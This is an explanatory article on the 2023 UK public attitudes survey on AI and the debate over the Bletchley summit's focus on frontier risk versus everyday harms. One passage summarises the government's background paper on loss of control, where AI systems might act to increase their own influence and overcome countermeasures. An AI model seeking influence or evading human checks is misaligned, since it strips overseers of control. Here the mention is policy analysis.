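# The 2023 UK public attitudes survey on AI and the dispute over the Bletchley summit's focus on frontier risk

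## The Bletchley summit and the two kinds of AI risk in dispute

*How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, is a survey of just over 4,000 adults in Britain about everyday uses of artificial intelligence, such as facial recognition at border gates, software that sifts job applications, and driverless cars. Five months after it came out, the British government hosted an international summit on the dangers of the most advanced AI models. Critics said that by choosing this subject, the government had ignored the public worries found in the survey and similar research. Computer Weekly reported in *AI Safety Summit* that trade unions and civil society groups called the summit a "missed opportunity", partly for putting speculative future risks ahead of existing harms.

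The dispute is about two kinds of risk. Everyday harms come from AI already in use and include unfair decisions on jobs or benefit claims, loss of privacy, fraud, and false information. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Many risks fit neither category, such as a cyberattack on a power grid or a terrorist group getting a chatbot's help with a pathogen. Much of the summit's agenda concerned these risks, so it is inaccurate to call the summit a meeting about extinction, although extinction was part of the reason for holding it.

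### Who met at Bletchley, and about what

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023 during a visit to Washington. The week before, hundreds of AI experts had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), referred to their warning. The plan was still fairly broad and covered the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". In early September, the government published five objectives for the summit, three of which named frontier AI. The other two concerned joint research on AI safety and the use of AI for good.

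The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees included 27 other governments, among them China's, as well as 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 academic and civil society organisations, and seven multilateral bodies such as UNESCO. The government had planned for around 100 participants, and about 150 came. Both institutes behind the survey had places, as did the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, two American groups known for their work on the harms of AI in use. Many other groups did not, and Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington wrote in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that most of the civil society organisations in town for the summit had gathered at the British Library instead.

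The UK government's introductory paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. In autumn 2023 that chiefly meant the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Because the definition is relative, a model that was at the frontier then is well behind it now. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who co-wrote the survey report, had already complained in July that the "moving-target term" left existing models out of regulation, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. His complaint about existing models fits the definition that four AI companies had put forward that month, which covered only models that *exceed* the best existing ones, better than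 it fits the government's, which also includes models that match them and so takes in the leading models already on sale.

The government also allowed the summit to consider narrow AI, meaning systems that perform one task or a small set of tasks, where such a system might be dangerous in itself. Most of the 17 AI uses that the researchers described to survey respondents are narrow, such as matching a face to a passport photograph or estimating cancer risk from a scan. The survey and the summit therefore differed in the technology they covered as well as in the harms.

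The summit was to focus mainly on two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. Misuse would include using a model to prepare a biological attack or break into critical computer systems. The UK government's background paper, *Frontier AI*, described two ways that control could be lost. People might hand over more and more important decisions to AI systems, because the systems are cheaper or better at making them, until taking the decisions back becomes very hard. Or the systems themselves might act to increase their own influence, which would require both a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures. The government noted that experts disagreed sharply about how likely this second possibility was.

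Officials said the summit would not focus on misinformation, bias and discrimination, or mass automation. They wrote that they did not mean to minimise these risks, but that existing international processes and each country's own policies were better places to address them. In Britain, these risks would be addressed through the work that followed from a white paper on AI regulation.

A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) described the risks to the public in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He started with chemical and biological weapons, moved on to terrorism, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and ended with the "most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity loses control of AI completely. He quoted the experts' sentence on extinction, then said that nobody needed to lose sleep over this risk yet and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders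 still had to act because the consequences would be so serious.

### What the summit did with everyday harms

Bias, privacy and the other issues the summit was accused of neglecting were still covered after its scope was fixed, and whether the charge is fair depends partly on how they were treated. The background paper has "societal harms" as one of three headings, alongside misuse and loss of control. Its discussion of bias under that heading mentions recruitment, lending and healthcare, all of which also appear in the survey.

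The UK government's programme, published on 16 October, listed four round tables on risk for the first day. They dealt with misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. Only the last was assigned everyday harms, which it listed as election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. That session was also about frontier models, so it did not strictly cover a council's benefits software or a police force's face-matching system.

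The chairs' notes on these sessions, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), show how much the discussions differed. In the session on loss of control, participants concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out for future models. They were describing models that needed a human prompt at each turn and usually failed at planning, which is no longer an accurate description of AI. In the session on society, participants called the risks of frontier AI "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Kamala Harris, the American vice president, used the word in a similar way in a speech at the US embassy in London the same day. She gave the example of an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" This is effective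 rhetoric, but it broadens "existential" to cover both sides of the dispute, and the narrower sense is the useful one for reading polls.

The UK government published the summit's joint statement as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), with the names of 28 countries and the European Union. The signatories first addressed risks in "domains of daily life", which they listed as housing, employment, transport, education, health, accessibility and justice. They said that fairness, accountability, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection needed attention, and called all of these issues "critically important". They then turned to frontier AI and its potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", singling out cybersecurity and biotechnology. But their agenda for future work was on frontier risk. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding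 of it and develop national policies with safety tests and more openness from developers, while on everyday harms they welcomed the efforts of other forums.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) shows much the same division. Participants agreed that misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability were "particularly pressing". They disagreed about which risks should come first, and many wanted current harms tackled as urgently as frontier risks. The concrete results were a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, an agreement on government-led tests of new models before release, and the launch of Britain's AI Safety Institute. Sunak had said the institute would look at everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, so its remit was wider than the summit's. For human rights and election integrity,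 however, the summary pointed to a Council of Europe treaty then under negotiation and to work among the G7 countries.

The charge that the summit ignored everyday harms is wrong, because the background paper, the programme and the Declaration all included them. Critics can accurately say, however, that governments acknowledged these harms at Bletchley but kept most of their new commitments for frontier AI.

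Officials must also have known about the other concerns. Before the summit, the government and its partners held 24 events with businesses, academics and civil society. According to the government's own summary, people at these events broadly accepted the frontier risks on the agenda and added others, among them deepfakes, financial crime, lost jobs and discrimination. The general public had a smaller part, through a question session on X, another on LinkedIn and a livestream of the speeches. None of these could show what a representative cross-section of the country thought, which requires a survey.

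### The institutes and the order of events

The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 with several partners to do research and policy work aimed at making data and AI "work for people and society". One of those partners was the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Both institutes attended the summit, and the Turing Institute had also hosted one of the official preparatory events, on British strengths in AI safety.

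Their survey ran in November and December 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the fieldwork began, and the news coverage that followed came too late to shape most of the answers. The researchers wrote that their results reflected British attitudes before the surge of interest in generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and sound. They analysed the data between January and March 2023 and published the results on 6 June, alongside the Ada Lovelace Institute's press release, *Majority of British public support ‘laws and regulations’* (2023). Sunak announced the summit the next day.

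Respondents answered the survey almost a year before the Bletchley summit, so they were not judging the summit or its priorities. They answered before the experts' statement on extinction, before the government had taken up "frontier AI" as a theme, and in many cases before they had heard of a chatbot that could write an essay. People connected the findings to the summit later, when they argued over what the government should discuss. The Ada Lovelace Institute also did so in a review of the wider evidence, *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), in which it urged that the talks on AI safety involve the people whom AI affects. In November 2024 the research organisation NatCen carried out a second survey for the two institutes, which it describes in *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*.

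### What a question lets people say

Much of the later dispute depends on how pollsters ask their questions. In a closed question, people choose from a list that the researchers wrote. In an unprompted question, they answer in their own words. The two can give very different results for the same public. After the 2008 American presidential election, pollsters asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their choice, using the same wording for everyone but showing only some of them a list of five issues. Of those who saw the list, 58% picked the economy, compared with 35% of those who answered without one, according to Pew Research Center (2025).

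The economists Ferrario and Stantcheva, in *Eliciting People's First-Order Concerns*, describe two ways in which a list can mislead. It may suggest an option that people would not have thought of, and it may leave out something that matters to them. Unprompted questions avoid both problems, but more people skip them because typing out a thought takes more effort than ticking a box, as Pew Research Center explains in *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*.

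Salience, or how readily an issue comes to mind, also differs from stated concern, or how worried people say they are once someone has raised the issue. A woman may tell a pollster that she is very worried about her pension, yet never mention pensions when asked to name the biggest problems facing the country. Both answers can be true, so people who disagree about whether the public cares about pensions can each quote the answer that supports their case. This is especially easy to do with a danger that is remote or has never happened, because little in an ordinary week brings it to mind.

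Finally, a survey cannot record a worry that it gives people no way to express. The British survey consisted mostly of closed questions about particular uses of AI. On targeted political advertising, for instance, respondents could say that the adverts would be irrelevant to them, that their personal data would be less secure or might reach third parties, that the technology invaded their privacy, or that people would see a narrower range of political views. These options were sensible for political advertising, but none of them covered the fear that AI might one day escape human control.

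There was a box for "something else", which 1% chose in that case, and the researchers reported that very few people wrote anything in such boxes anywhere in the survey. The empty boxes do not show that nobody had other worries, because people were working through a twenty-minute questionnaire and each box asked about one particular application, not about AI as a whole. The researchers also said, among the survey's limitations, that they did not consider their lists complete. Nor do the empty boxes show that the public was secretly anxious about extinction in 2022, since finding that out would have required asking about it.

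## What the survey asked and what it found

The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute drew their sample from a random probability panel run by the research company Kantar, which recruits panel members by random sampling instead of letting them volunteer. This guards against hearing mainly from people who like filling in surveys. In November and December 2022, 4,010 adults in England, Scotland and Wales completed the questionnaire, 252 of them by telephone because they did not use the internet or preferred to talk.

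The researchers chose 17 specific uses of AI and gave each a short description. To keep the questionnaire short, they asked each person about only nine. Everyone answered questions about unlocking a phone with their face, and roughly half the sample, or 2,000 people, answered questions about each of the others. For each use, people said whether they had heard of it, how beneficial they thought it would be and how concerned they were about it. They then ticked as many options as they liked from lists of possible benefits and concerns. The survey ended with three general questions about explaining and governing AI.

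With about 2,000 answers, the margin of error for each use is roughly 2 points either way. For a result near 50%, the usual formula for a simple random sample gives 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,000), or 2.2 points. The researchers also gave some people's answers more weight so that the sample matched the population, which makes the true margin somewhat wider. Differences of two or three points between uses therefore mean little.

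Many of the uses were new to respondents, so they relied heavily on the survey's short descriptions. Only 19% had heard of AI that assesses welfare claims and 34% had heard of AI that estimates cancer risk from a scan, compared with 93% for face unlocking. People read that the cancer software learns from past patients' scans and gives a doctor a prediction, but they were not told how often the prediction is wrong.

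### Benefits and concerns in 2022

Most people thought that each of 11 of the 17 uses would be beneficial. Cancer detection ranked highest at 88%, followed by facial recognition at border control (87%) and in policing (86%). Over half were concerned about each of six uses: driverless cars (72%), autonomous weapons (71%), targeted advertising for products, targeted advertising for political parties, software that sifts job applications, and virtual assistants that answer questions about people's health. Most people also thought the health assistants would be beneficial.

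People worried most about driverless cars and autonomous weapons, which are hardly everyday uses of AI. The researchers did not ask about personal experience of either, because few respondents were likely to have any. Weapons that select their own targets concerned 71% of people, while software that assesses benefit claims, a much better example of an everyday harm, concerned 44%. These results make it hard to cite the survey as evidence that the public worries more about AI already in use than about future AI.

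Many people approved of using AI to detect cancer but still worried about it. Eighty-two per cent saw earlier detection as a benefit, and 42% expected the software to be more accurate than a doctor. But 56% worried that doctors would rely on it too heavily, and 47% that it would be hard to know who was responsible for a mistake. Only 19% expected it to be less accurate than a doctor, so most of the worry was about how the software would affect doctors' judgement.

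The researchers calculated a net benefit score for each use. They converted each person's ratings of benefit and concern to values from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("very") and subtracted concern from benefit, so scores could range from −3 to +3. Someone who thought a use very beneficial and was somewhat concerned about it would score 3 − 2 = 1. Cancer detection had the highest average, at 1.58, and the lowest average was −0.73. Benefit outweighed concern for ten uses, and concern outweighed benefit for five: the two kinds of targeted advertising, job sifting, driverless cars and autonomous weapons. Benefit and concern were almost equal for welfare assessment and virtual health assistants, at 0.04. A score near zero is ambiguous because a person who sees great benefit and great danger gets the same score as one who sees neither.

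The specific concerns were often about the people and institutions around the software. The table lists the two concerns that respondents chose most often for some of the uses.

| AI use | Most common concern | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer risk from a scan | Overreliance on the technology (56%) | Unclear who is responsible for mistakes (47%) |
| Sifting job applications | Overreliance on the technology (64%) | Less able to consider individual circumstances (61%) |
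| Facial recognition in policing | False accusations (54%) | Unclear who is responsible for mistakes (48%) |
| Driverless cars | Unreliable (62%) | Unclear who is responsible for mistakes (59%) |
| Autonomous weapons | Overreliance on the technology (54%) | Unclear who is responsible for mistakes (53%) |
| Robotic care assistants | Loss of human contact (78%) | Job cuts (46%) |
| Smart speakers | Sharing of personal data (57%) | Inaccurate answers (51%) |
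| Targeted product advertising | Invasion of privacy (69%) | Sharing of personal data (68%) |

Transparency was another common concern. About half the respondents thought it would be harder to understand how employers had decided on job applications (52%) or how banks had decided on loans (49%).

Some respondents, however, evidently ticked drawbacks that did not worry them much. On welfare assessment, 55% ticked the concern that software would be less able than an official to consider individual circumstances, although only 44% had called themselves concerned about this use at all. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as the share who accept that a problem exists, not the share who are worried about it.

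Discrimination, a central theme for many critics of AI, ranked low as a concern. Only 19% thought that job-sifting software would be more likely than recruiters to discriminate, while 41% thought it would be less likely to. The corresponding figures for welfare assessment were 13% and 37%. People may have had a poor opinion of human recruiters and officials, and the survey covered the whole population, most of whom face little risk of racial discrimination.

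Asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 62% of respondents chose laws and regulations. The next most common choice, at 59%, was clear procedures for appealing to a human. The Ada Lovelace Institute announced the first result as majority support for laws and regulations. That reading is reasonable but slightly loose, because the question was about comfort and the option combined bans on some uses with guidance on all of them. The 62% may not agree on how strict the laws should be.

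### What the first survey could not measure

The appendix to the report by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute lists every concern respondents could choose for the 17 uses of AI. None of the options mentions human extinction or losing control of advanced AI, so the survey could not show how people ranked everyday harms against existential risk.

The option closest to a fear for humanity was overreliance, which resembles, on a small scale, the gradual handover of decisions to AI described in the government's background paper for Bletchley. But a person who ticks "overreliance" in a question about cancer scans is thinking of a doctor relying too much on AI, so the answer is weak evidence of a fear for humanity.

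The lists also omitted two everyday harms, fraud and deliberately false information. Because the options differed from one use of AI to the next, the survey is a poor guide to which everyday harm worries people most. For example, respondents could choose loss of human contact only for care robots and invasion of privacy only for advertising. The researchers wanted more deliberative research, in which a small, varied group learns about an issue and discusses it before giving its views, to find out how people weigh such concerns against benefits.

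The sample also had too few people from ethnic minorities. It included 261 Asian and 90 Black respondents, so for most of the uses only about 45 Black people answered, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points. The researchers saw hints that Black respondents were more concerned about discrimination by facial recognition, but could not be sure. The survey had no respondents from Northern Ireland, and people without internet access or much free time were harder to reach.

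### The second survey, a year after Bletchley

The second wave ran from 25 October to 24 November 2024, and the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute published the results on 25 March 2025. This time the sample came from NatCen's random probability panel. NatCen invited 5,650 people and 62% took part, giving 3,513 respondents from all four nations of the UK. The researchers cut the list to eight uses of AI and asked every respondent about all of them. Six were repeated from 2022, and the two new ones were mental health chatbots and general-purpose large language models.

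Large language models had also been the main technology at Bletchley, so the questions about them were an obvious place to ask about the summit's risks. By late 2024, 61% of people had heard of the models and 40% had used them. The models were seen as beneficial by 63% and concerning by 47%, and their net benefit score was 0.38. From a list of concerns, people most often chose the loss of their own problem-solving skills (66%), bias (50%), and offensive or harmful content (47%). The list also covered copyright, energy use, jobs, data security and responsibility for mistakes. But the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute again left out extinction and loss of control, as well as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, unless "harmful content" is read loosely enough to include such help. The second survey is therefore no better than the first at showing how the public ranks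 the two kinds of risk.

Views of benefit had barely moved since 2022, but concern had grown. The largest reported rise in concern was for welfare assessment, from 44% to 59%. Net benefit scores remained high but fell slightly for cancer detection (from 1.58 to 1.34) and facial recognition in policing (from 1.23 to 1.17). The score for robotic care assistants fell from positive to −0.07. The share who said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable rose from 62% to 72%.

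The researchers surveyed different people in each wave, from different companies' panels, and in 2024 they deliberately recruited extra people on low incomes, with few digital skills, or from Black and Asian backgrounds. They weighted both samples to match the population but still call the comparisons indicative rather than conclusive. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of about 3 points between the waves on a single use. The 15-point rise on welfare and the 10-point rise on laws are far larger, and the two panels would have to differ a lot to account for rises that large.

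The rise in concern about driverless cars, from 72% to 75%, is borderline. The institutes count it as an increase, so they say that concern grew for all six repeated uses. NatCen counts only five, leaving out driverless cars, and its version is safer to quote.

In 2022, 41% of people said that an independent regulator should be most responsible for the safe use of AI, and in 2024 58% did, but these figures should not be compared. Respondents in 2022 could choose no more than two bodies from the list. In 2024, the figures for just four of the options add up to about 180%, more than the total for all seven in 2022, so the limit had probably been removed.

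The second survey also had a new question about online harms. Two-thirds of people (67%) said they had come across at least one of four kinds at least a few times: false information (61%), financial fraud (58%), deepfakes (58%) and content promoting violence, abuse or hate (39%). The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release on the results, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), called these harms "AI-related". However, the question was about harms that *may* have been AI-generated, and for each kind at least 20% of people were unsure whether AI had been involved. Seeing a deepfake is also different from being harmed by one. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how many people AI has harmed, though it is good evidence that people often come across suspicious material online.

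In the most lopsided result of the two surveys, 94% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about harmful AI-generated content spreading online. Officials had said Bletchley would not focus on misinformation, among other subjects. But the researchers did not ask for a comparable rating of any frontier risk, and it is easy to be concerned about something already described as harmful in the question.

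The larger minority samples, of 433 Asian and 198 Black respondents, partly filled the gap left by the first survey. The researchers invited every Black member of the panel but could recruit only 198. Facial recognition in policing concerned 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people, compared with 39% of the public as a whole. On welfare assessment, 71% of Black people were concerned, compared with 59% overall. Both groups were more positive than the public about large language models, which 80% of each group thought beneficial, compared with 63% nationally. Once the researchers took income, education and other characteristics into account, being Black no longer had a statistically significant effect on net benefit scores, but low income did for most of the uses.

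Political views made some difference too. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, used the same data to compare the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third. The right-wing group was more positive about nearly every use, especially welfare assessment, where its net benefit score was 0.2 and the left-wing group's was −0.6. The gap came mostly from greater concern on the left, as the two groups saw similar benefits. Support for regulation was equally high in both groups.

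### Polling on regulation in late 2025

In December 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute released another poll, which dealt only with regulation. Hersey (2025) reports in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* that only the day before, the technology minister had all but ruled out a general law on AI any time soon. In *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025), the institute's associate director, used the results to argue that the government was out of step with the public.

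The poll covered 1,928 UK adults, and 89% said that independent regulation of AI was important. The same share agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are "proved to be safe, even if this slows things down". Almost three-quarters agreed that some uses should be restricted or banned on ethical or social grounds, even at an economic cost, and 82% supported mandatory safety testing. Most respondents (84%) were also concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's.

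The 89% figure for safety before speed probably overstates how many people would accept a long wait for a product they wanted, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them and few would oppose safety. Still, the preference for safety is clear enough. Respondents did not agree with everything, since only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries on AI if that meant lighter rules. The preference also fits the second survey, in which 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a harmful product.

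The poll is much less informative about which dangers people had in mind. "Safe" could mean safe from biased hiring decisions, from fraud or from a loss of human control, and someone worried about any of these could have agreed with the statement.

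## How critics used the evidence against the summit, and the replies

*What do the public think about AI?* ties the survey to the Bletchley summit more directly than any other document. The Ada Lovelace Institute published this rapid review of existing research in October 2023, shortly before the delegates met, to help policymakers at the summit and afterwards. It covered 14 representative surveys, nine deliberative processes, six studies based on interviews or focus groups, and one peer research study, in which people from the community concerned do part of the research. Most of the studies were British, and the institute did not claim to have found all the relevant research.

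The institute cited its 2023 survey under almost every heading to show that people judge each AI use separately, that many expect employers to rely too heavily on software, and that they want an independent regulator and a way to appeal. Research using other methods produced similar findings. One juror in a deliberation on biometrics accepted using the technology to withdraw money from a bank, but saw different problems with police using it to identify people in the street. Because the results of surveys, juries and interviews are consistent, it is fairly safe to say that people are uneasy about software that decides who gets a job, a loan or a benefit.

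The institute made a stronger claim about the summit itself in a note on the word "safety". It wrote that public views can help to show where policymakers' attention, "for example in national security", does not reflect people's main concerns. Two sentences earlier, it had admitted that its evidence "was not necessarily or explicitly framed by questions about 'safety'". This is a bigger problem for the claim than the institute acknowledged, because researchers have to let people compare concerns to find out which are their main ones. The institute described no study in which people weighed biased hiring software against, say, an AI-assisted cyberattack.

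The evidence was thinnest on foundation models, the general-purpose AI systems discussed at Bletchley. For these, the institute relied on one qualitative study by the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, in which participants brought up jobs, bias, inaccuracy and the models' lack of emotional understanding. The review does not establish the claim about the public's main concerns, though the claim could still be right.

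### The same case without the survey

Most of the criticism did not rest on polling. In September, two of the institute's staff, Davies and Birtwistle (2023), urged the government in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’* to define AI safety broadly. They sorted harms into accidents, misuse, harms in the supply chain (such as poor conditions for the workers who help to build AI) and structural harms (such as too much power in a few companies). They argued that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would exclude every existing system. They also argued that danger depends on the setting as well as the model, so a system far behind the frontier can do unexpected damage when someone puts it to a new use. Their evidence was about harm rather than opinion, so they did not need the survey, and they did not mention it.

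The open letter that called the summit a "missed opportunity" followed on 30 October. Its coordinators were the TUC (the federation of British trade unions), the Open Rights Group (which campaigns for digital rights) and Connected by Data (which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI). The signatories told Sunak that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" and was "overly focused on speculation". Their examples of real harm included "being fired from your job by algorithm" and unfair profiling for a loan, but they cited no survey.

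Press reports described the signatories as more than 100 organisations, although the coordinators' summary included experts and campaigners in that figure. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and the main American and European union federations. Neither of the institutes behind the survey is among the signatories Cantwell-Corn names in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, or in the longer list in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. The coordinators mentioned only "individuals associated to" the Turing Institute.

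The Ada Lovelace Institute did sign a joint statement on the summit's first day, with 11 other organisations and experts who were attending, but the Turing Institute did not. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), the signatories called on governments to enforce the laws that already apply to AI and to add new ones on independent testing, redress and legal liability. They cited "a decade's worth of evidence" of harm, but again no survey. They also presented action on present harms as groundwork for addressing later risks, which may explain why the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank best known for work on extreme risks, was willing to sign. Another signatory, Marietje Schaake of Stanford, chaired the summit's round table on society that day. According to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), participants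 in that session also wanted better use of existing tools and clearer guidance on how existing rules apply.

Some critics made claims about the public without citing evidence. Gina Neff, who ran the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy in Cambridge, told the radio station LBC that the things most people care about, such as digital skills and working with powerful AI tools, were not on the summit's agenda. Not all the critics came from the unions and the left. On the website ConservativeHome, Kuszynski (2023) argued in *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism* that regulation should deal with unemployment and inequality, and that existential risk should be left to philosophers.

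The survey appeared again after the summit in a report from the AI Fringe, a week of public events held in London alongside the official meeting. In a chapter edited by the Ada Lovelace Institute, civil society groups cited the survey and a YouGov poll as proof that the public "overwhelmingly support strong regulation of AI". This somewhat overstates the survey's findings, which had touched on regulation, because respondents were not asked how strong the laws should be. The groups separately argued, without polling to support it, that the new AI Safety Institute's focus on frontier AI was too narrow.

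### The People's Panel on AI

Connected by Data also ran an experiment that came closer to finding out what the public would want from a summit like this. Its *People's Panel on AI* (2023) set out a plan for the Sortition Foundation to select 12 people at random, who would follow the week's events and deliver a verdict. Eleven people from across England took part. They knew little about AI on the Monday.

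Over four days, members of the People's Panel on AI went to Fringe sessions, tried out generative AI tools and discussed what they had learned with professional facilitators. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), they also watched a recording of the summit's working groups reporting back, and met a panel of experts that included an official from the government's technology department.

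The panel made seven recommendations:

- a global governing body for AI that includes citizens as well as experts and governments
- a British system of governance with citizens "at the heart of decision making"
- a campaign to raise awareness of AI, including risks such as addiction to social media
- training and support for workers, perhaps with money from employers
- a continuing national conversation, with the panel kept on
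- collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs
- openness from everyone involved, for example through something like an aircraft's black box, which investigators could examine when an AI system goes wrong

Most of this is about who decides and on what terms. The members came closest to ranking risks when they reviewed the summit and the Fringe together, a discussion Tim Davies (2023) reported in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*. They were glad to have heard about jobs, education and elections, and that the Bletchley Declaration had recognised the importance of AI safety. They wanted more on current harms, particularly through social media, on climate change, on the power of technologists, and on "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction".

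Misuse of that kind was central to the Bletchley agenda, so the panel did not side entirely with the critics. Its members evidently saw no need to choose between present harms and catastrophic ones. This is striking because the people around them leaned towards the critics. Connected by Data had helped write the open letter, Mozilla had signed it and funded the panel, and the Fringe existed partly to widen the discussion beyond frontier AI. However, loss of control appears in neither the recommendations nor the review.

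Eleven people are too few to represent the country, and they did not agree on every point. The panel is still a useful example of what people may ask for once they have had time to learn about the subject, which a twenty-minute questionnaire cannot give them.

### From public worry to the summit's agenda

One version of the critics' argument depends on public opinion. It holds that people worry about harms from AI already in use, that AI policy should answer to the people it affects, and that the summit should therefore have been about those harms. Few critics stated the argument this directly, and many could make their case from the harms alone, without claiming that people worry about them.

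The opening claim is true as a statement about worry, but it supports the conclusion only if people worry *more* about present harms than about the risks on the Bletchley agenda. Neither the survey nor the evidence review had compared the two. In October 2023, supporters of action on extreme risks could also cite public opinion. In Content Engine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*, campaigners cited a poll in nine countries for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. They said most people in each country shared experts' concerns about controlling future AI and about its use for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

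Davies and Birtwistle argued, with good reason, that policy should answer to those affected because AI harms fall unevenly. Deepfake pornography mostly hurts women, for example, so which harms are significant depends on whom one asks: "safety for whom, and from what?" People who have lost a job or a benefit to a faulty system also know things about it that its developers do not. But the same principle applies to catastrophes. If someone used AI to start a pandemic, it would affect almost everyone, including people who had never thought about the danger.

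Public concern also cannot establish how likely a danger is. Voters may decide how much to spend on flood defences, but their worry is little evidence of how high the river will rise. Sunak had based the case for the summit on how serious the consequences could be and on warnings from AI developers, not on public fears. Margetts (2023), in *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit*, reached a similar view, though she was more sceptical. She directs the Turing Institute's public policy programme and had disliked the summit's "narrow focus", but thought that research into the likelihood and impact of existential risk was necessary whatever one's opinion of it.

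Critics replied that the wrong people were judging the likelihood. The open letter's signatories objected that the companies building frontier systems "now seek to shape the rules". The signatories of the joint statement warned against treating a narrow section of the industry as the main experts on risk. UKTN's opinion piece *The AI Safety Summit was a success* argued instead that industry leaders deserve credit for warning about their own products, as tobacco executives would have if they had been more open about smoking. A company can issue a sincere warning and still hope to gain from the rules that follow, so its motives are a poor guide to whether the danger is real.

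The two sides were closer on the remedy than they sounded. Sunak said governments should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework", and six days later the joint statement's signatories used almost the same phrase.

The critics' argument is stronger where the experts disagree. If nobody can say whether a catastrophe is a remote or a serious possibility, how much effort to put into preventing it is partly a political choice. The public is entitled to a say in that choice, even if its worries do not measure the risk.

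### Why a narrow summit, and was it the right one?

The UK government defended the summit's scope largely as a division of labour. In its introduction to the summit, it argued that frontier risks needed an "urgent international conversation", and that the meeting should complement work on everyday harms in other forums and in domestic policy rather than duplicate it. It also wanted a "small and focused discussion" over two days, with wider events beforehand for the other issues.

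A week after the summit, Matt Clifford, the technology investor who had represented Sunak in preparing it, explained the urgency to MPs, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Clifford expected 2024's models to cost 10 to 100 times as much, and said that even their makers could not predict what they would be able to do.

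He also argued that governments in particular had to act. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before release, but private companies lack the secret knowledge needed to test for the worst cyber and biological threats, and they would be under competitive pressure to cut testing short. This reasoning was behind the agreement on government-led tests, and it is a good argument for a meeting of governments and AI developers. A regulator that investigates unfair hiring software could not have done the same job.

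Clifford was less willing to defend the contrast both sides had drawn. He told the committee's chair that bias was a safety risk, rejected the split between long-term and short-term risks, and called it "completely legitimate" to say that AI's harms go far beyond catastrophe. Ministers made a similar point the next day in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), reporting participants' view that work on frontier risks was "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms.

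Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave the summit one of the warmer reviews from outside observers in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He wrote that governments and companies had held no such conversation when the internet was young, and that people now suffer daily cyberattacks as a result. He thought the alternative to Bletchley was no summit, rather than a better one. But he did not champion the existential case, and feared that overstating it would divert effort from present risks. Hawes and Hall (2023), in *After the Summit*, also judged the meeting "in many ways a success", and noted that its organisers had faced difficult questions about scope and invitations.

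The government's defence has weaknesses. Everyday harms also cross borders. Davies and Birtwistle pointed out that many are best dealt with while a system is being developed, and that most leading developers are in a few countries, where other governments have little influence over them. That is a reason to discuss such harms internationally. The need for a small meeting explains why the agenda had to be short, but not which topics should have been on it. Nor does it explain the choice of guests, since trade unionists could have taken some of the executives' places without making the meeting larger.

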